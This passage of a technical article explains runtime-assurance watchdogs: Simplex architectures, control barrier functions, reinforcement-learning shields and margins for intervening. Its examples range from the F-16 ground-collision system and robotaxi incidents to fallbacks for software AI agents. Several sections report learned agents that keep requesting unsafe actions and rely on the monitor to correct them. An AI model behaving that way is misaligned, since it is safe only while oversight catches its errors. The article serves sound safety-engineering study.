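The guarantee also requires the monitor to test the state that a command would lead to, but the monitor tests only the current state. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this. They had little computing time to spare, the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable region, and the problem never arose in their experiments. They also varied the parameters of their model by 5 per cent and found no point on the edge of the ellipsoid from which the fallback failed. The margin between the ellipsoid and the edge of the recoverable region compensates for the missing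 prediction, but nobody has proved that it is always large enough.

Even a complete proof covers only the machine in the designers' model. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) considers a pendulum balanced on a cart whose wheels become damaged, increasing the friction. The proof is still mathematically correct, but it no longer describes the cart. RSimplex adds a monitor that estimates how far the plant's behaviour departs from the model. If the estimate passes a threshold, a more robust fallback takes over, even if the state is still well within the safe region. The guarantee requires a known limit on how much the damage can change the plant's behaviour and assumes that the sensors and actuators still work, so it would cover the damaged wheels within that limit but not a failed motor.

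### Places where the system can stay

Designers usually use their knowledge of the machine to choose a backup set, such as a standstill for a car. The set can also be a path, such as a loiter circle that an aircraft can keep flying until its fuel runs low.

Hobbs and colleagues include fuel in their example of a spacecraft flying near another that is in a circular orbit. The chaser must stay at least $R_{\min}$ from its target and must not run out of fuel. It can wait at a fixed distance ahead of or behind the target, on the same orbit. Alternatively, it can drift around the target on an ellipse. If $x_1$ is its distance from the target outwards from the central body and $x_2$ its distance along the orbit, the ellipse is

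$$x_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}x_2^2 = b^2.$$

The closest point on the ellipse is $b$ from the target, so the path is safe if $b \geq R_{\min}$. To stay at least 100 metres away, the chaser needs an ellipse at least 200 metres wide and 400 metres long. In the model, it can follow either path forever without using its engine.

Real spacecraft do not follow such paths perfectly. Many backup sets, such as a single position or an exact orbit, have no volume, so the smallest disturbance takes the machine out of them. Designers therefore look for a controller that steers the machine back, or for a larger safe region around the set.

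Even when a fallback state is safe, the manoeuvre needed to reach it can be dangerous. The designers of the F-16's ground-collision system ranked their requirements as "do no harm", "do not interfere" and, last, "prevent collisions". The system must not start its roll and pull-up while the aircraft is refuelling in the air, landing, flying too slowly, or flying at too high an angle to the oncoming air. It must also stay inactive if a subsystem it relies on has failed. With a faulty navigation unit, for example, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The pilot has no automatic protection in these conditions, because the designers judged that an untimely recovery could be worse.

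A watchdog can also have several fallbacks. The F-16's system for avoiding the ground has only one manoeuvre, but a related system for avoiding other aircraft considers nine. Some designs wait until only one manoeuvre would still work, and then use it. This gives the watched system more freedom, but the watchdog has to check more paths and has nothing left to try if that one fails.

### Black-Box Simplex

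Proving beforehand that a fallback is safe is often too difficult. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, note that no direct method produces a trusted fallback and decision logic when the plant's dynamics or constraints are nonlinear. In their design, an unproved planner suggests fallbacks, and the watchdog checks each one during operation.

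Suppose a car's watchdog has stored a plan to brake to a standstill and stay there. The watched system proposes to keep driving at the same speed for one more second. The planner adds braking to a stop after that second, and the watchdog simulates the whole plan. If the car would stay within its bounds throughout and could remain at the final standstill, the watchdog sends the first command and stores the rest of the plan.

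A second later, the planner might produce a plan that would make the car hit a lorry, or its software might fail and produce no plan. In either case, the watchdog uses its stored plan, and the car starts to brake. The watchdog also uses the stored plan if it cannot finish checking a new one in time.

Mehmood and colleagues prove by induction that this is safe. The watchdog starts with a plan that is safe indefinitely and replaces it only with another that has passed the same check. If it runs out of commands, it repeats the last one, which might be to stay stopped. It therefore always has a safe plan, whatever the watched system and the planner do. The proof requires a safe plan at the start, a correct check and an accurate model of the plant. Mehmood and colleagues do not consider the need for an accurate model overly burdensome, because standard control methods need one too.

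A watchdog that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this theorem. A second theorem shows that the watched system keeps control throughout if each of its commands leaves a safe plan available, the planner always finds such a plan, and the watchdog accepts every safe plan. A poor planner therefore causes needless interventions but does not endanger the system.

The researchers tested the design only in simulation. In one test, 12 robots started around a circle and had to reach the opposite side. The watchdog fell back on a stored plan ten times, and every robot arrived. The closest any two robots came to each other was 1.724 units, and the minimum allowed distance was 1.7.

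They also simulated groups of F-16s flying towards the centre of a circle. The planner used neural networks based on a two-aircraft collision-avoidance system, which they had adapted for larger groups. With three aircraft and no further checks, one pair passed only 175 feet apart. Under Black-Box Simplex, with a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest pass was 1,602 feet. With four aircraft, both versions were safe. The original collision-avoidance system kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex let them pass at 1,600 feet, so the aircraft made much smaller detours under Black-Box Simplex. In the largest test, 15 aircraft stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

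Separations so near the limit show how little the watchdog interfered, but they leave almost no room for error in the model. Checking also takes time. On the researchers' laptop, the simulation ran one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, and the system made a decision every two seconds. If the laptop simulated 15 aircraft one after another, it could look only about seven seconds ahead between decisions. A longer check would not finish in time, so the watchdog would have to use its stored plan. The aircraft would still be safe, but the watchdog would have taken control from the watched system only because the computer was slow.

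*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes designs that reduce this computation by checking one step ahead and running the longer calculation only if that step would leave the region already known to be recoverable. It concludes that any safe switching rule is limited by how well its designers have characterised that region.

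### When to hand control back

Once a fallback takes over, the watchdog needs a rule for ending the intervention. An unlatched fallback releases control as soon as the condition that triggered it clears. A latched fallback keeps control until a separate release condition is met, which might be a fixed time, a particular system state, or a person's decision.

Unlatched control gives the watched system as much freedom as possible, but it can make the machine switch rapidly back and forth, which engineers call chatter. A car at the edge of its recoverable set might brake, move back inside, accelerate to the edge and brake again, which is unpleasant for passengers and wears out the brakes. The pendulum example avoids chatter by using two thresholds. The fallback takes over when the instability index reaches 1 and keeps control until the index falls below 0.1. Because the index grows with the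 square of the distance from balance, the pendulum must return to within about a third of the distance between balance and the edge.

The F-16 system holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground, then returns control to the pilot. Other systems stay in the fallback until a person supervises a reset. This gives someone time to find out what went wrong, but the fallback must stay safe until the reset. A release rule can fail by ending the fallback too early or by continuing it after it has stopped being safe.

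### Robotaxis that moved too soon or waited too long

Stopping works well in a laboratory. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, worked with small testbed cars that sometimes collided. She improved the vision system, which then reported the cars correctly at least 99 per cent of the time in trials, and made it report its confidence in each location to the other components. If a car's location was too uncertain, the car stopped. This was safe because nobody was under the car and there was no traffic behind it.

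On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to about 7 miles an hour, according to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month.

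Cruise explained in a November 2023 recall report to the federal road-safety regulator that its software had wrongly classified the crash as a side collision, and so commanded the car to pull out of traffic instead of staying where it was. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed how the software responds to crashes.

Pulling over is a sensible fallback after a minor scrape, since a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another crash. But it was safe here only if the software had identified the type of collision correctly and the car could move without hurting anyone. The car had already stopped, which is the usual fallback for a car, and then it moved again. Keeping it stopped after any collision with a person until someone had checked around and under it would have prevented the dragging, provided that the software could recognise such collisions. If it could not, the car would have had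 to stay stopped after every collision.

Waymo's taxis had the opposite problem on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Some stayed stopped at junctions, adding to the congestion. Waymo said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up and some waited too long for an answer. The company said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

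Once a car requested confirmation, it had to wait for a person to answer. The design relied on requests being rare and arriving at different times. Suppose ten people each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they answer 20 a minute. If 60 cars ask at the same moment, the last answer arrives after three minutes. A test of one car at one dark junction would not reveal this problem, because the power cut affected many cars together. The power cut also changed the effect of stopping, since each stationary car made it harder for other traffic to move.

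### The missing safe state of software agents

A software agent that deletes files, sends messages or moves money can reach stages of a task at which it is unsafe to stop, even though it has no momentum as a car does. The usual fallbacks are to do nothing, refuse the action, ask a person or roll back the changes. Each works only if there is a safe state to stay in or return to.

Doing nothing is a safe fallback only if the present state is acceptable. Suppose an agent moves £500 between two accounts by withdrawing it from one and then paying it into the other. If a watchdog halts the agent between the two steps, the money is in neither account. Databases solve this with transactions, which apply either all of a group of changes or none. But a transaction usually covers only one system, and an agent may be working with a bank, a supplier and an email account at once.

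Refusing one action can leave a task half-finished in the same way. Suppose an agent is replacing a payroll program's database password. It has already cancelled the old password when the watchdog refuses the next command because it would change a protected file. The refusal follows the rule, but it leaves the payroll program unable to reach its data. If the watchdog had considered both steps together, it could have refused the first one, while the old password still worked.

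Asking a person for help works only if someone is available, understands the situation and can answer before it gets worse. A backlog like Waymo's could easily occur with agents, since a failure at one widely used online service could make thousands of them ask for help in the same minute. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the oversight duties in the European Union's AI Act are ill-suited to systems intended to run largely without people. A company that uses an agent to reduce supervision may not have anyone ready to supervise the agent when it stops.

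Rolling back works only if the agent has kept a record of the earlier state and nobody outside the system has acted on the change. Restoring a deleted file from a backup is easy, unless the agent has deleted the backup too. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a trial in which an AI agent ran a vending machine at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*. The agent lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A watchdog could restore the prices in the agent's database, but not recover the console. The agent might cancel the fish order before the supplier shipped it, but after delivery someone would have to look after the fish.

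Designers can often create a safe state by reordering the steps of a task. An agent can install and test a new password before it cancels the old one, or make a copy before it deletes the original. The rule from Black-Box Simplex would also help. Before each step, the watchdog would require a checked plan for completing or undoing the task from the state that step would produce. The plan would be only as reliable as the watchdog's model of the outside systems, which may reject a command or change their data without warning.

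Some actions have no safe fallback once they are taken. For example, nothing can make a recipient forget a confidential email. The last safe state is the one before the action, so the watchdog has to decide whether to allow the action while still in that state. A delay can give the watchdog more time. If a mail program holds every message for 30 seconds before sending it, cancelling remains a fallback during that time.

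## Choosing how the watchdog intervenes: take over, correct the action or remove options

Designers who have a safe fallback still have to decide how much of the watched system's command the watchdog should overrule. It can take over completely, correct the command just enough to make it acceptable, or remove the unacceptable options before the watched system chooses. The car approaching a wall shows how these differ. Its position $x_1$ is negative until it reaches the wall at zero, $x_2$ is its speed towards the wall, and its acceleration $u$ lies between $-1$ and 1. While it is approaching, it can still stop in time if

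$$h = -2x_1 - x_2^2 \geq 0.$$

Suppose the units are metres and seconds, so the car is slow and has weak brakes. It is 2 metres from the wall and moving at 1 m/s, so $h$ is 3. The watched system keeps commanding full acceleration.

### Taking over

A watchdog that takes over passes every command until $h$ falls to a small threshold, say 0.1, and then brakes fully. (Hobbs and colleagues print this condition with the inequality reversed, but their explanation makes clear the fallback acts when $h$ is small.) The car accelerates for another 0.725 metres and reaches about 1.57 m/s before the command jumps from 1 to $-1$. Full braking holds $h$ constant, so $h$ is still 0.1 when the car stops, 5 centimetres from the wall.

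A watchdog that takes over leaves the watched system unrestricted until the last moment. It needs only a fallback and a way to test whether the fallback would still work. The fallback can be crude, so this approach suits a fixed manoeuvre such as the F-16's roll and pull-up.

A threshold as small as 0.1 works only if the watchdog checks continuously. A watchdog that acts at intervals has to test the state the command would lead to, which can cause chatter.

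Suppose the watchdog checks every tenth of a second and passes a command only if $h$ would still be above zero at the next check. The car speeds up to 1.5 m/s and starts to brake. Acceleration uses up less of $h$ at lower speeds, so once the car has slowed to 1.1 m/s, the watchdog passes one more request to accelerate, and the car lurches forward in the middle of its emergency stop. It then brakes to a standstill 2 centimetres from the wall. Although every command is safe, the car keeps edging forward, braking and backing away (the fallback is a constant acceleration of $-1$) for as long as the requests continue.

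Latching the fallback, or using a higher threshold for handing control back, stops the switching. For this car the two remedies have much the same effect, because full braking never raises $h$ while the car is moving forward, so control cannot return until the car has stopped and backed away. A gentler remedy is to blend the two commands as the car nears the edge. For example, the blend could run from $h = 1$, where the request passes unchanged, to $h = 0$, where the fallback has full control. At $h = 0.5$, a request for full acceleration and a fallback of full braking would then average out to coasting. Hobbs and colleagues describe such remedies as heuristics and offer correction as the alternative.

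### Correcting the command

A correcting watchdog lets $h$ fall, but only in proportion to how much of it is left:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \geq -\gamma h,$$

where $\gamma$ is a positive number that the designers choose. If $h$ fell exactly at this limit, it would follow $h(0)e^{-\gamma t}$, which gets ever closer to zero without reaching it. Any slower fall keeps $h$ higher still, so a car that starts in the recoverable set stays there. If some available command can always satisfy this condition, engineers call $h$ a control barrier function.

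As before, $h$ changes at the rate $-2x_2(1+u)$ while the car is approaching. Putting this into the condition and solving for $u$ gives a limit on acceleration:

$$u \leq \frac{\gamma h}{2x_2} - 1.$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the limit at $x_1 = -2$ and $x_2 = 1$ is $3/2 - 1 = 0.5$, so the watchdog cuts the requested acceleration from 1 to 0.5. At $x_1 = -0.5$ and the same speed, $h$ is zero and the limit is $-1$, which is full braking.

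In general, the watchdog finds the allowed command nearest to the requested one, $u_{\text{des}}$:

$$\min_{u}\; (u - u_{\text{des}})^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad -2x_2(1+u) \geq -\gamma h, \quad -1 \leq u \leq 1.$$

This is a quadratic program, a problem of minimising a squared quantity within linear limits. With one command, the solution is the lower of the request and the limit. For a robot arm with several motors, the program adjusts all the commands together. Each further bound adds an inequality.

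Under this watchdog, the car in the example never exceeds about 1.07 m/s and never brakes at much more than half strength, even though the watched system commands full acceleration throughout. The smoother motion comes with less freedom, because the watchdog starts to interfere 2 metres from the wall, 0.7 metres before a takeover would occur. A larger $\gamma$ postpones the correction: at $\gamma = 4$, the limit at 2 metres is 5, so the watchdog leaves the command unchanged. Hobbs and colleagues simulated both forms on this system, starting from rest 1.75 metres from the wall. The correcting versions were slightly more conservative than the ones that took over.

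Correcting the action requires knowing more about the machine. The designers need a function $h$ with usable derivatives and a model in which the command $u$ enters linearly. The command also has to affect $dh/dt$ directly. If they had used the distance to the wall, $-x_1$, as $h$, its rate of change would be $-x_2$, which doesn't contain $u$, so the watchdog couldn't directly change that rate by adjusting the command.

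A correcting watchdog with an explicit formula for $h$ can work without a fallback, but Hobbs and colleagues recommend one for cases where the program has no solution. This could happen if a gust pushed the machine outside the recoverable set. It could also happen if two bounds conflicted, such as when avoiding the wall requires full braking but a limit for standing passengers rules it out. Without a formula for $h$, the watchdog can simulate a fallback and apply the condition to points along the predicted path. It must then calculate how a small change in the present state would shift each point, which takes more computing than the simulation alone.

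The nearest command is also not always the most useful. A robot heading straight for a pillar may stop in front of it, because slowing down changes the command less than steering around the pillar would. The program minimises the change at each moment and has no information about where the robot is going.

Designers can combine correction with taking over. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robots for a competitive "touchdown game", the watchdog uses a neural network to assess whether an action is safe. The watchdog takes a fixed number of small steps from the proposed action to look for a nearby one that the network certifies. If it finds none, a learned fallback takes over.

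### Removing options

In 2015, Roderick Bloem and colleagues proposed attaching a "shield" to a system to enforce safety rules while it runs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program called the agent tries actions and receives rewards. The agent gradually changes its policy, the rule it uses to pick actions, to earn more reward. At each step, the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. In the paper's example, the controller of a hot-water tank should learn to save energy, although nobody knows exactly how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

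The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Water flows out at up to 1 litre a second and, when the inlet valve is open, flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The designers write these rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. The rule for closing the valve is

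$$G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{close} \wedge XXX\,\text{close})\big).$$

$G$ means "always" and each $X$ means "one step later". If the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must stay closed for the two seconds after that.

An algorithm combines the rules with a simplified model of the tank to make a two-player game with 602 states. The environment chooses how the water level changes, within the known limits on the flows, and the controller opens or closes the valve. The controller loses if it ever breaks a rule.

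The algorithm can solve such a game by working backwards. It first marks the states that break a rule as lost. It then does the same for every state from which the environment can force the game into a lost state whatever the controller does, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The remaining states are the recoverable set of the simplified model. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines them the same way, as the states from which some strategy stays safe whatever the environment does. For each state, the shield lists the actions that are certain to lead to another recoverable state.

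For the tank, the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. An open valve has to stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres if nobody draws any water. Starting from 93 litres, the level could reach 99, but starting from 94 it could reach the tank's limit of 100. The 93-litre threshold follows from solving the game, so nobody had to write it into the rules.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield forbids an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and everything observed so far, the action could lead to a violation that no later choice could rule out. The proof covers only environments that fit the model. If the inlet could deliver 3 litres a second, for example, the shield would still permit opening the valve at 93 litres, which could flood the tank.

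The car can have a shield too if it has a fixed set of commands. Suppose it can only accelerate fully, coast or brake fully, and receives a new command every half second. The table compares the three forms of intervention at a speed of 1 m/s, when the watched system's proposed command is full acceleration. The takeover threshold is 0.1 and $\gamma$ is 1.

| Distance from wall | $h$ | Command after taking over | Command after correcting | Options left by a shield |
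|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 5 | 1 | 1 | accelerate, coast, brake |
| 2 m | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | accelerate, coast, brake |
| 1.5 m | 2 | 1 | 0 | coast, brake |
| 1 m | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | coast, brake |
| 0.5 m | 0 | −1 | −1 | brake |

A shield can give the watched system a list of safe actions and let it choose the one that best serves its goal, such as coasting instead of braking. But the system has to be able to read the list. For systems that cannot, Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield after the agent, where it replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. The agent can also rank several actions, and the shield then executes the highest-ranked safe one. This arrangement works with a finished policy that nobody intends to retrain.

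### From grid worlds to machines with many variables

The original experiments were small. In a grid of 15 by 9 squares, a robot had to visit two regions without hitting a wall or a moving opponent, and the algorithm built its shield in 0.6 seconds. A simulated car learning to drive around a block never crashed with a shield, but without one it was still crashing at the end of training. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and did not change the agent's performance. In the water tank, agents found an optimal policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one.

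These results show that a shield need not make learning slower or worse, but the tasks favoured the method because they had few actions and the designers could write down a suitable model of the danger. Alshiekh and colleagues consider the need for such a model their method's main drawback, but they think it is unavoidable if the safety of an action depends on the state of the environment.

Work from 2025 and 2026 addresses how to scale safety filters, which are watchdogs that operate directly on a machine's continuous variables. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) note in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that computing the recoverable set exactly does not scale beyond six continuous variables. The simulated car in their benchmark, Safety Gymnasium, has more than 40, so they trained neural networks to estimate which states are recoverable and to act as a fallback.

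They compared two ways of using these networks. One watchdog relied on the network's estimate of whether a state was safe. The other simulated the proposed action followed by the learned fallback, and allowed the action only if the simulated car came safely to a stop. The tasks were to drive to a goal among pillars and to circle quickly inside a square wall. In five training runs of each task, the simulating watchdog allowed no violations. The one that relied on the network's estimate allowed some, but fewer than occurred under two standard training methods without a filter. As in Black-Box Simplex, the fallback didn't need its own proof of safety, because the simulation checked the outcome of using it.

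*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) includes both shielding and switching in the same Simplex-style layer around a learned controller.

### What the watched system learns behind the watchdog

Suppose the car's controller is still learning, and its reward depends on getting close to the wall quickly without hitting it. A policy of always requesting full acceleration works very well if the watchdog takes over when needed. The watchdog does the braking and the controller still gets the reward, so the controller has no incentive to learn to brake. If someone then removes the watchdog, the same policy, starting 2 metres from the wall, drives the car into it at more than 2.2 m/s.

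Designers can discourage an agent from requesting unsafe actions by subtracting a penalty from its reward whenever the watchdog intervenes. Alshiekh and colleagues consider both this penalty and giving the agent the ordinary reward for whatever action their watchdog, called a shield, takes instead. With the ordinary reward, the agent can learn a policy that includes unsafe requests and is optimal only because the shield corrects them. A penalty teaches the agent that a request was unsafe without letting it do any damage, but the final policy may still include such requests. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

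*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) tested how often agents come to depend on a watchdog. The researchers trained 880 agents, with ten random starting points for each set-up, then tested each agent with the watchdog on and off. One task was to balance a pendulum. In the others, a spacecraft starting 100 to 150 metres from another had to approach within 20 metres and arrive at less than 0.2 m/s. The watchdog enforced a speed limit that fell as the two spacecraft came closer. The table gives the docking results for agents that trained with PPO, a common learning algorithm, and a watchdog that simulated its fallback and took over when necessary.

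| Docking task | Penalty for interventions in training | Success with watchdog on | Success with watchdog off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

On the pendulum, the agents succeeded every time with or without the watchdog. Hamilton and colleagues found that agents sometimes become dependent on the watchdog. Even in the same set-up, whether an agent became dependent varied with the random numbers it started from. Penalizing corrections made dependence less likely but did not prevent it in the two-dimensional task, where it also lowered success with the watchdog on. Alshiekh and colleagues saw a similar drawback in their larger grid, where the only agent to find the best route could rank three actions and received no penalty for corrections.

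The form of intervention also affected learning. Watchdogs that took over worked best when they used a precomputed formula for the safe set. Hamilton and colleagues attribute the advantage of taking over to the watchdog stepping in later, which let the agents try more varied actions. Corrections guided agents to their first successes sooner, but the agents then needed more experience to do well. The agents that most consistently performed well without a watchdog had also trained without one, receiving a penalty for breaking the bounds. Learning this way required them to break the bounds, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a real spacecraft.

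Oh and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion because they consider how well the system performs when the watchdog stays in place permanently. They prove that a perfect filter, one that passes every safe action and replaces every unsafe one, does not reduce performance in the long run. The agent can still follow any safe policy, since the filter leaves safe actions unchanged, and any other policy it tries becomes safe once filtered. The best result achievable with the filter therefore equals that of the best safe policy. In their experiments, agents behind a filter earned at least as much reward as those that trained without one.

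The theorem covers only a policy running with its filter, so it does not contradict the docking results. It also describes the limit of successful learning, and a real training run can stop far short of that limit. In the three-dimensional task, agents trained with no penalty succeeded only half the time, even with the watchdog on. A filter that refuses some safe actions may also remove the best policy. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that leaving one term out of a learned filter's training kept the filter valid but made it too restrictive, and the agent controlled its machine less well.

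In other experiments, agents learned to stay within the bounds. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, published in 2025, trained an agent to steer a drifting car. Early in training, the filter changed the agent's requests heavily, and the car still strayed so far from its path that the run ended early. Later, the agent made smoother requests and the filter made few corrections. The agent probably learned this because forcing the filter to steer made it follow the path badly and lose reward, whereas the car at the wall loses no reward by leaving the braking to the watchdog.

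In *Learning When to Act* (2026), agents chose both a command and how long to hold it before sending another. With the watchdog on, they needed 1.27 to 1.84 times fewer control steps per run, and a reward designed to encourage stability could not replace it. But when the researchers fixed the holding time in the pendulum task and let the agent learn only the command, the watchdog intervened at 80.6 per cent of steps. Designers would miss such frequent intervention if they tested only for safety, but they can detect it by recording what the watched system requests as well as what the machine does.

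Two papers from autumn 2026 accept that the agent will depend on its filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, so that robots learn to "cooperate with the filter" and avoid needless overrides. *FAITH* gives the agent no reward for safety and deploys it together with its filter. This filter is also learning, so it needs examples from near the edge of the recoverable set, where an improving agent might seldom go. *FAITH* therefore keeps old records of unsafe and nearly unsafe moments so that the filter does not forget them.

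An agent that relies on its watchdog is safe only while the watchdog works. The F-16 system switches itself off when a subsystem it needs has failed, and a trained pilot can carry on without it. A dependent agent could not, and its designers would lose the extra protection that comes from an agent usually behaving well on its own. If the watchdog might ever be off, they need to penalise interventions in training and test the agent alone in a simulator, even if this reduces performance somewhat. If the watchdog will always be on, they can leave out the penalty, but changing the watchdog's margin later may then require retraining, because the agent learned to work with the old one.

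## Setting the margin between missed dangers and needless interventions

The speed limits for the car approaching a wall are correct only if the watchdog has accurate numbers. In practice, it works from sensor readings that are slightly wrong and slightly out of date, and from a braking rate that someone measured on another day. If it waits until the calculated edge of the recoverable set to step in, the car will sometimes already be past the real edge, so the margin has to cover these errors.

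For the car 50 metres from the wall, with a half-second delay and braking at 8 m/s², the limit was 24.6 m/s. But suppose the designers know only that the braking rate will be between 6 and 8 m/s², depending on the tyres and the road. To be sure of stopping, they have to use the lower figure:

$$v \leq -6 \cdot 0.5 + \sqrt{(6 \cdot 0.5)^2 + 2 \cdot 6 \cdot 50} = 21.7 \text{ m/s}.$$

Errors in the sensors reduce the limit further.

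| What the watchdog allows for | Highest speed it permits at 50 m |
|---|---|
| Half a second of delay, braking at exactly 8 m/s² | 24.6 m/s |
| Braking as weak as 6 m/s² | 21.7 m/s |
| The wall also being up to 2 m closer than the reading | 21.2 m/s |
| The car also going up to 0.5 m/s faster than the reading | 20.7 m/s |

On a day when the brakes work well and the readings are accurate, every intervention between 20.7 and 24.6 m/s is needless. Allowing for ice would cause far more needless interventions. If braking could be as weak as 2 m/s², the limit would be 13.2 m/s (about 47 km/h), and the watchdog would enforce it even in summer. The braking parameters in RSS pose the same problem.

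Adding up the worst cases can also protect against a combination that almost never happens. If three independent errors each reach their worst value one time in a hundred, all three do so together one time in a million. Designers can choose a smaller margin that covers most combinations, but the watchdog will then miss some dangers. With better information, such as readings from a more accurate distance sensor, they can reduce the margin without missing more dangers.

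### Why most alarms are false when danger is rare

Suppose a watchdog checks a million actions and ten of them are dangerous. It stops 99 per cent of the dangerous actions and wrongly stops only 0.1 per cent of the others. It will therefore step in about 1,010 times, and about 1,000 of those interventions will be needless. If $p$ is the share of actions that are dangerous, $s$ the share of dangerous actions that the watchdog stops, and $f$ the share of acceptable actions that it stops, then

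$$P(\text{danger} \mid \text{intervention}) = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f} \approx 0.01.$$

Catching every dangerous action would barely change this result. For half the interventions to be justified, $f$ would have to fall a hundredfold, to about one in 100,000.

A watchdog that raises about 1,000 false alarms can still be worth having. If a needless intervention costs £10 and a missed danger costs £1 million, the false alarms cost about £10,000 and the watchdog prevents losses of almost £10 million. In general, if $c$ is the cost of a needless intervention and $L$ the cost of a missed danger, intervening is worthwhile when the probability of danger is above $c/(c+L)$. Hobbs and colleagues use lift doors as an example where false alarms matter little. The doors should almost never miss a person standing in the way, and if they keep reopening for no reason, people can usually take the stairs. A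 needless pull-up in a fighter jet matters much more, because it interrupts the mission.

This calculation assumes that people leave the watchdog on. A watchdog that stops 99 per cent of dangers when it is running, but that users switch off half the time, stops only about half of them overall. One that catches 90 per cent and stays on stops far more.

The US Air Force had this problem with the F-16. According to Air Force Magazine, engineers had fitted six warning systems to keep pilots from flying into the ground. The warnings often came too early and annoyed pilots, who ignored them or switched the systems off. Warnings also could not help a pilot who had passed out. Amy Burns, who managed the collision-avoidance programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told the magazine that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed.

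### Acting at the last moment

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control instead of relying on the pilot to respond. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of terrain heights. In flight, the system uses satellite and inertial navigation to find the aircraft's position on the map, and builds a profile of the highest ground ahead. The autopilot starts the recovery as soon as the aircraft's forecast path touches this profile, as Thuloweit explains in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*. During the recovery, the aircraft pulls up at about five times the force of gravity.

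Hobbs and colleagues list requirements including safety buffers around the terrain profile, and terrain data accurate enough to avoid needless recoveries. If the map might put a ridge 100 feet too low, the buffer has to include those 100 feet everywhere, even where the map is right.

Earlier systems measured their margin as a height above the ground, whereas Auto GCAS measures it in time. In the May 2016 dive, the aircraft lost more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds, or over 900 feet a second. At that rate, a margin of 1.5 seconds is more than 1,350 feet, but for an aircraft sinking at 50 feet a second it is only 75 feet. A fixed height that was safe for the steep dive would therefore cause constant false alarms on a low-level mission. According to Air Force Magazine, the F-22 programme nevertheless chose a preset altitude and adopted only the recovery manoeuvres from the laboratory's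 software.

In a 1995 flight study, researchers measured how much time to allow. Pilots flew towards the ground at different speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and pulled up when they reached their own comfort limit. After each run, they rated the timing and their anxiety, which helped the researchers identify pull-ups that were earlier or later than intended.

Hobbs and colleagues describe the resulting scale, on which zero "time available" is the point where an immediate recovery would only just scrape the ground. The researchers set the threshold for a needless recovery at 1.5 seconds before that point, because an alert pilot would already have acted by then. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, use the term "nuisance budget" for the interval between these two points, when a recovery is neither needless nor too late.

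According to Burns, the team designed Auto GCAS to act when between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds remain before the last chance to recover. Acting this late makes it far more likely that the danger is real. Suppose that pilots make 100,000 dives and pass out in ten of them. Five seconds before the last chance to recover, all the aircraft are still descending, so an intervention would be needless 9,999 times out of 10,000. Suppose that by 0.8 seconds, all but five of the alert pilots have pulled up. Ten of the 15 aircraft still descending then have unconscious pilots. The system does not need an instrument to detect whether the pilot is awake, because an alert pilot would usually have turned away from the ground already.

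However, acting this late leaves little room for delay. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, quotes Mark Skoog on an earlier test programme in which pilots could always override the autopilot. In some recoveries, a 0.3-second override led to the loss of hundreds of feet of altitude. This is consistent with the 2016 dive, where the aircraft's descent rate equalled about 270 feet in 0.3 seconds. Skoog said the team finished the programme knowing that total pilot override would reduce protection.

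### Why preventing collisions came last

Pilots can interrupt an Auto GCAS recovery or turn the system off because its requirements put doing no harm and not interfering ahead of preventing collisions. In Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, an Air Force account of the system, not interfering means letting pilots fly low-level missions, attack ground targets, manoeuvre in air combat and fly in close formation.

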